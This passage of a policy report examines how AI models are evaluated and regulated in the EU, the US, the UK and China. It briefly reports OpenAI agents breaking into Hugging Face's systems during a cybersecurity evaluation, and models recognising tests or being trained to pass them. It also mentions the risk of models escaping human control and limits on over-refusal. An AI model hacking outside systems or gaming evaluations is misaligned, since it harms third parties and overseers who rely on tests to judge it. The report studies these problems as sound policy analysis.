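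SB 53 makes companies' own promises partly enforceable, though it doesn't let the state block a model. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model above a certain threshold and the company releases it anyway, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company can avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules give companies a reason to promise less. The penalty is also small compared with the EU's maximum fine, which would be $300 million for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion.

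New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, though it requires faster incident reporting and creates a state office to oversee developers.

### Three proposals in Congress

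Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals for federal law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a recent change. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft from around the time of the June order would have temporarily overridden some of those laws.

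Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which called for model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that varied by developer size. It was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

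The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, by which time developers may have released several more generations of models.

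### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute has more testing experience than most government bodies, but no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. It relies on developers for access, time and information. When it could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, it had no power to block the release. Its work is broader than CAISI's and includes research on persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots.

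China's rules, in force since August 2023, come closest to setting a pass mark for release. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses only internally.

A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to test such a service, and a national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. The 2024 standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including political content the state forbids, discrimination, and violations of privacy and business ethics. The company tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of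 a set of permitted ones. The 5% limit discourages developers from passing the test with a model that refuses almost everything.

A fixed pass mark is clear, but chance affects which models pass. On 1,000 random questions, a model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time has about a one in six chance of reaching 90%. A model can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers, however serious they are. And the test is partly a tool of censorship, so a good result shows that a model follows both the government's rules on speech and ordinary safety rules.

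### Who has to act when results are unclear

Evaluations often produce unclear results, as when Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed the company's threshold for known biological weapons. How an unclear result affects release depends on who has to act. In China, and under the proposed MONITOR Act, officials must approve a model before it goes on the market, so an unclear result delays release. Under the AI Act, the developer can release the model unless the Commission has grounds to intervene, so release can usually go ahead despite the doubt. However, signatories to the Code of Practice must first judge the risk acceptable, which puts some of the burden back on them.

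Requiring approval before release offers more protection if a single release could do irreversible damage. It also delays useful models and gives officials a reason to ask for certainty that no test can provide. Letting regulators intervene later burdens developers less, but it depends on their ability to get evidence quickly and their willingness to act.

### Harms short of catastrophe

The American federal arrangements and the two state laws on frontier models deal almost entirely with catastrophic or national security risks. A developer could satisfy all of them without finding out whether its model treats women and men differently or makes lonely users lonelier. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, but xAI challenged it in court and, according to Pillsbury, the US Department of Justice intervened in the case. No regime now in force specifically requires a developer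 to test whether a model will cause people to lose their jobs.

The AI Act covers more social effects than the American rules do, although many of its duties don't involve evaluating a model. Since August 2026, it has required some AI systems to notify users that they are dealing with AI and to mark the content they generate. Developers of general-purpose models must also record or estimate how much energy a model used. The AI Office can request this figure, and so obtain some of the environmental information that developers have stopped publishing, but the public has no right to see it.

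The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring an evaluation of societal impact, because they apply to particular uses. Mondaq, a legal news service, lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among those uses. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will have to test the software's accuracy and examine its data for bias. Public bodies and some businesses will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they use it.

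The amendments postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until December 2027, a European employer can let a model rank applicants without these checks, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

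## Why evaluation research does not meet policy needs, and proposals to change that

Governments and companies now base important decisions on evaluations that researchers mostly designed for other purposes. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the research and interviewed 16 experts, and concluded in July 2024 that existing evaluations appeared to serve companies' needs or academic curiosity more than the interests of regulators or the public. Four of the experts worked for companies that develop foundation models, four for independent evaluation organisations, and eight in universities or civil society.

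### The field in 2024 and since

The institute sorted the problems into three classes. The theoretical problems arise because the models are so general that a test may not match any particular use, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The practical problems include high costs and results that change with the wording of a prompt. The social and policy problems are that outsiders lack access, affected people have little say, and results are rarely enough to decide what to do. The institute expected funding to ease the practical problems but thought the others would need more than funding.

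Thirteen of the 16 interviewees agreed that evaluations can show a model is unsafe but can't prove it is safe. They were divided on whether anyone could set meaningful safety thresholds. Some thought this was possible only for a narrow use, while others thought enough research would make it possible more generally.

The institute also ranked three ways in which governments could use evaluations, starting with the most workable:

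1. Exploration: officials test a model without a particular worry in mind, to learn which risks deserve attention.
2. Investigation: a regulator suspects a problem and designs a test to confirm it or rule it out. Interviewees doubted that the result would count as legal evidence, but a bad one could justify a closer look at the company's internal data.
3. Licensing: a model has to pass before a company can sell it or release it to the public.

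The same flaws do more damage further down this list. For example, a test of 100 models, ten of them dangerous, might flag eight of the dangerous models and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Officials using the test only to explore would lose some time examining 26 models more closely. If regulators licensed only the models that passed, they would keep 18 harmless models off the market and approve two dangerous ones. Developers would also have a stronger reason to train their models to pass.

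Government institutes' access to models before release has improved since 2024. That spring, the press reported that the UK institute was struggling to get models early, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Now 11 jurisdictions have an institute or similar body that tests foundation models, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's website. The American centre, CAISI, has agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

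In 2024, interviewees also said that worrying results rarely slowed a release. Several companies have since added safeguards or restricted a model because of test results. Some American lawmakers now want to use evaluations for licensing, which the institute ranked last. The theoretical problems have changed least, since there is still no accepted way to convert a score into an amount of harm.

### Policy questions and research answers

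Policymakers and researchers often ask different questions about the same model. The table gives typical examples.

| Policy question | What research usually reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk acceptable? | A score, such as 94% of harmful requests refused | The expected harm, and a limit on it |
| Compared with what? | Other models | What people would use or do without the model |
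| For whom? | An average over all test questions | Results for particular groups, including people who don't use the model |
| What action follows? | Usually nothing | A response that somebody agreed on in advance |

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim points out that a score of 90% may be excellent or merely good, depending on the test. Comparing two models gives a noisy indication of which is more capable, but little information about how capable either is in absolute terms. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees had the same difficulty with dangerous capabilities. If a model scores higher on a test of weapons knowledge, nobody can say how much the risk of an attack has risen.

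Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests that policymakers ask what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For example, a company that uses medical exam results to support a claim that its chatbot helps the public make medical decisions would need evidence that exam results predict what patients do. The Oxford trial found that a model's strong medical knowledge did not lead to better decisions by its users.

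Governments are partly responsible for the mismatch. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires measurable risk tiers but gives developers too little guidance on how to build them. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. China's 90% pass mark is a partial exception because it is measurable, but it limits the number of unacceptable answers in a test rather than harm.

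### Benchmarks compared with the EU's list of risks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured part of the mismatch by checking six public benchmarks against an EU list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities that may contribute to systemic risk. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that agreed most closely with them, then labelled all 194,955 questions. The researchers decided which capabilities and propensities mattered for each of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, because the Code doesn't link them.

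| Systemic risk | Relevant questions | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (knowledge of such weapons) |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber skills) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

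The 88.2% figure greatly overstates how well manipulation is covered. Only 642 of the questions, about 0.3%, concern manipulation directly. Most of the 88.2% comes from 104,640 questions that Gemini linked to hallucination, which means stating false information as fact. Many of these are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, where a wrong answer may show only a gap in the model's knowledge. Another 56,249 questions concern bias, and 96.4% of those come from BBQ, whose accuracy score is more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. Questions with several labels can also be counted more than once.

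The study's totals are also inflated. It counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, but the test has only about 14,000, and most of the others are practice questions supplied for training. Removing the extra questions would shrink the large categories most and could hardly improve coverage of weapons or cyberattacks.

A more serious limit is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics, as well as the SecureBio biology tests, which their own survey had found both OpenAI and Anthropic using. Developers also run confidential tests of dangerous capabilities, such as Anthropic's biology trials. The study is therefore good evidence that the best-known public benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance with the Code, but it doesn't show that developers fail to test for these risks. The researchers reply, fairly, that confidential tests do little for public accountability.

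*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) shows that public tests can cover more of the Code when researchers choose them for that purpose. It sorts 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks under the same four risks and runs them on 18 models. It tests each item in its original form, in a rewording that keeps the intent, and as part of a longer task for an AI agent, so readers can see whether a good result depends on the wording.

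The items cover many risks, but there are few for each. If they were evenly divided, each risk would have about 297, and a model that failed none of them could still have a failure rate of 1% on similar items. The AI Office also can't learn from a dashboard which score is good enough.

### Incentives to build other tests

Researchers and companies have little reason to build the tests that regulators need. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that careful evaluations are slow and bring little money or status. Benchmarks often become standard for reasons unrelated to policy. For example, after OpenAI used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to evaluate GPT-3, other developers adopted it because this made comparison easy. An interviewee who built evaluations had assumed people would care about them, but found that those who did mostly wanted a total score that made their own model look better.

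Companies can also benefit from not knowing about their models' flaws. One interviewee said that some companies deliberately avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them accountable if flaws came to light later. A legal duty to test removes this advantage, but a company can still choose an easy test if the law doesn't specify which test to use.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that the problem goes beyond individual companies, because the people who measure AI work under the same competitive pressures as those who build it. As developers learn what evaluators look for, models get better at the tests without necessarily becoming safer or more useful. Some results may still be useful, but a test tends to lose value once a good score brings customers or permission to release a model.

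### Access and its limits

In 2024, outside evaluators often depended on personal contacts to get access to a model, and some studied open models, though the results might not apply to commercial ones. Access has since improved, but much of it comes late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

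Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. They could then examine models used only within the company, check whether the company monitors all of them, and study a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Apollo hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the proposal, but that doesn't affect whether its point about timing is right.

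OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge. He thinks it may still satisfy the weaker commitments in the White House accord.

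Even full access would not guarantee a useful evaluation, a problem raised in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator working inside the company can check whether monitoring covers every internal model, because that is a matter of fact, but estimating the chance that a future model will escape human control is much harder. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. Companies do publish alignment test results, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

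Access produces evidence only if the evaluator has a specific claim to test, a method that could prove it wrong, and the freedom to publish the result.

### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

Independent evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies whose models they test. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators had admitted being careful because "we want them to let us back in" (*'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026, reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost). An evaluator who fears losing access may soften a finding even if no money is involved.

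A company can also get a flattering result from honest evaluators by publishing selectively. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1%, and five evaluators each estimate it without bias, but with normally distributed random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 0.65%, so a company that commissions all five and publishes only the lowest will, on average, understate the model's failure rate by about a third. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees suggested that evaluators should declare their plans publicly before they start, which would make unfavourable results harder to hide.

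Critics also question where evaluators get their staff and donations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes close ties between the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations, and both the AI industry and charities associated with effective altruism. This movement tries to do the most good with its money, and many of its members worry about extinction from AI. The head of one organisation in the forum, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, Axios, September 2026) reports similar criticism.

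These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. Someone who hopes for a job at an AI company may understate a danger, while someone whose donors fear human extinction may overstate it. Neither possibility shows that a particular result is wrong. If an evaluator publishes the method and data, others can check the result without having to trust the evaluator. Checking is harder when the company controls access to the model, because critics can't repeat the test.

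### Cost, affected people and unclear instructions

Evaluation is expensive partly because much of it requires skilled people. Red teamers need expertise in the subject, and engineers may have to adapt a test to each model. Some results are out of date before the evaluators finish. Large developers can afford evaluation more easily than small ones. One interviewee knew of a smaller organisation that did not release a model because it could not carry out a bias audit. A strict testing law could therefore strengthen the largest companies, even if it applied equally to all developers.

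Twelve of the 16 interviewees said that affected people are not involved in designing evaluations. As a result, tests can omit whole kinds of harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research that found covert racism in a language model's responses to a dialect. A test for openly racist statements could miss this, but people who speak the dialect might have suggested testing for it. Independent evaluators said that clients had never asked them to involve affected communities.

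Involving people properly costs money, and one evaluator asked whether the public or the auditors should pay. The institute also warns against exploitation. A company might ask volunteers to describe harms they have suffered, turn their accounts into test questions and then release the model regardless of the results. Participants would have more influence if they also helped decide which results should stop a release.

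Regulators have often failed to explain what they need. Many also lack staff who could design a test or challenge a company's results, and companies can pay such people more. New laws may not always be necessary, at least in the United States. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing laws on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and government purchasing already authorize rigorous, continuing evaluation. For example, before buying a chatbot, a government department could require test results on the kind of work it does.

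### Accredited auditors and embedded evaluators

California has begun to regulate evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that sets standards for "independent verification organisations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

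Accreditation could exclude incompetent evaluators and those with obvious conflicts of interest. The main objection is that the science isn't ready. An accredited accountant applies rules that the profession largely agrees on, but nobody can certify that an evaluator uses the right method for measuring loss of control if no such method exists. Cotra supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Accreditation makes more sense for questions that evaluators already know how to answer, such as whether a company's filter blocks as many requests as the company claims.

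In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked all leading developers to let evaluators work inside their companies. They said evaluators should have full control over what they write and disclose their methods, findings and the access they had. To keep evaluators independent, AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the result. The signatories also asked for several evaluators per company, who should be able to report where they disagree.

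The forum has a separate, longer standard on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it overlooks past consulting work, pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary while he is testing its model. Better disclosure rules could cover the job offer, but not the evaluator's hope that the company will invite him back. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, though it would need enough expertise to choose well.

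### An industry standards body

Another proposal is for developers to agree on common tests through a standards body. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's law on verification, has called on countries and leading AI companies to create standards committees. Developers know their models best and can update a technical standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Common tests would also let a buyer compare two companies' results, which is often impossible now.

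But companies that write the standard have an interest in choosing tests they can pass. They may also prefer requirements that are easy for them to meet but expensive for smaller rivals. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that standards committees are typically closed to the public. Giving regulators, independent scientists and affected groups a share of the votes would help, as long as somebody pays for their time. Even then, a standards body can legitimately decide only how to measure a risk, since how much of that risk the public should bear is a political question.

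### Public institutes with secret tests

A public institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can keep its questions out of their training data. The UK AI Security Institute already keeps details of its methods confidential for this reason. The Ada Lovelace Institute supports confidential tests, partly because a company that knows a regulator's exact questions can prepare its model for them without reducing the risk.

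But as with the classified American benchmark, outsiders can't check whether a secret test is any good, or whether officials changed the result under political pressure. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested documents about the American framework and sued, and the government released 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed very little.

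An institute could keep only the current questions secret. It could publish its method, the pass criteria and the results, release old questions when it replaces them, and let outside experts inspect the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. This would be enough secrecy for a test of medical advice or hiring bias, though tests involving weapons would need more.

### Protection for outside researchers

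Researchers who test a model without the developer's permission may break its terms of use and lose their accounts. In a 2024 open letter that the Ada Lovelace Institute quotes, researchers asked for two kinds of "safe harbour". One would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, and the other would stop companies from closing the researchers' accounts. Researchers would have to follow established practices for disclosing security flaws.

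Protecting outside researchers is among the cheapest proposals, and it would help people whom companies would never hire. But it is hard to apply, because a researcher who tries to get a recipe for a nerve agent may send exactly the same messages as a criminal. If the company must know in advance who is a researcher, somebody has to approve applicants and could exclude critics. A university or public agency would be a better choice than the company. Protected researchers also still can't see what happens inside a company, so they complement embedded evaluators but can't replace them.

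### Tests for particular sectors

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends tests that meet specific regulators' needs. A medical regulator could test the advice a model gives patients, while a labour regulator could test how it ranks job applicants. In each case the evaluator knows who will use the model and what counts as harm, so thresholds are easier to set. Prandi and colleagues similarly suggest specialised tests for the neglected risks in the EU's Code, rather than one large benchmark that covers everything. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that evaluators need data on AI's secondary effects, which are hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

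Sector tests are expensive to maintain when the same model has hundreds of uses and changes every few months. Weidinger and colleagues warn that case-by-case evaluation rarely scales. Some important uses also have no obvious regulator, including companionship, which many people seek from chatbots. And a regulator that looks only at hospitals or only at banks may miss a fault that affects both. Sector tests work best for high-stakes uses that already have a regulator, alongside a smaller set of general tests for dangers that exist in any product.

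### The OECD roadmap

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* combines several of these ideas. Its authors, who write in their own name and not the OECD's, recommend that governments and companies:

- balance common tests with tests adapted to different languages, cultures and uses
- test throughout a system's life
- develop qualified examiners and better ways to explain results to the people affected
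- adapt tests to each organisation's role, since a company that builds a model and one that uses it face different questions
- create an efficient process that draws on many countries and groups, and on existing work by safety institutes and standards organisations

One argument for shared tests is that they would make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders, even if some countries required the tests and others left them voluntary. This is plausible, because a company could run a test once and send the result to several regulators.

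The roadmap's weakness is that its five steps are hard to disagree with. It leaves open who should pay and who should decide. It also doesn't explain what to do when its aims conflict, which is where governments most need advice. For example, a test adapted to Swahili speakers is harder to compare with one for English speakers, and consulting people around the world may take too long for a fast process.

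### Whether to act before evaluations mature

Policymakers must either act while the tests are still poor or wait for better evidence, a choice that Bengio and colleagues describe as the evidence dilemma. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* attributes this dilemma to the difficulty of assessing the risks of a fast-changing technology.

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, q the chance that a proposed measure would prevent the harm, h the harm over the next year if the danger is real, and c the cost of the measure over the same year. If officials can drop the measure once they know more, acting now is worthwhile when:

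p × q × h > c

If a measure costs $100 million and is certain to prevent a $2 billion harm, acting makes sense once the harm is more than 5% likely. If the measure has only a 10% chance of working, the harm has to be more than 50% likely. People who agree about how likely the harm is can therefore still disagree about a law, because they have different opinions of the tests it relies on.

The case for waiting rests mainly on a low q. Requiring developers to pass a bad test costs money, encourages them to train for the test and may give the public false confidence. One academic interviewee doubted that clear regulation was possible when even the people who build evaluations disagree about what they measure. Laws are also harder to repeal than the formula assumes. The cost c includes the benefits people lose when a useful model arrives late, such as better medical diagnoses. Anyone who imagines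 a large enough h can also justify almost any measure.

Those who want to act sooner reply that demanding strong evidence favours developers, because most countries allow a release by default. The developer also holds much of the information and may have no duty to collect the rest. If the law requires proof of harm before it requires anyone to look for harm, developers benefit from not looking. For an irreversible catastrophe, conclusive evidence might arrive only when the catastrophe does. A government that waits until it is 95% sure acts as if a perfectly effective measure cost 95% as much as the harm it would prevent.

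This argument is strongest for severe, irreversible harms and for measures that are easy to reverse. It doesn't justify every precaution. No test can prove that a model is safe, so a strict demand for such proof can prevent any release, much as a strict demand for proof of danger can prevent any regulation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends using evaluations now, but only alongside other protections, such as incident reports, monitoring after release and the power to withdraw a product. It compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Extra layers help most when they fail in different ways. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous models together miss 0.1%, but three checks that can all be fooled in the same way, for example by a model that recognises tests, may still miss 10%. Monitoring real use therefore adds more protection than another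 test of the same kind.

Governments can also require developers to produce evidence before requiring them to pass a test. Developers could be required to keep records of failures, report incidents, give evaluators access and publish the reasons for their safety claims. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence about risk consists of companies' private judgements. These requirements cost little and don't depend on choosing the right pass mark, so they make sense to many people on both sides of the dispute. They could still become an excuse to study a danger without ever acting on it. A government can make that less likely by announcing in advance what findings would lead it to intervene.
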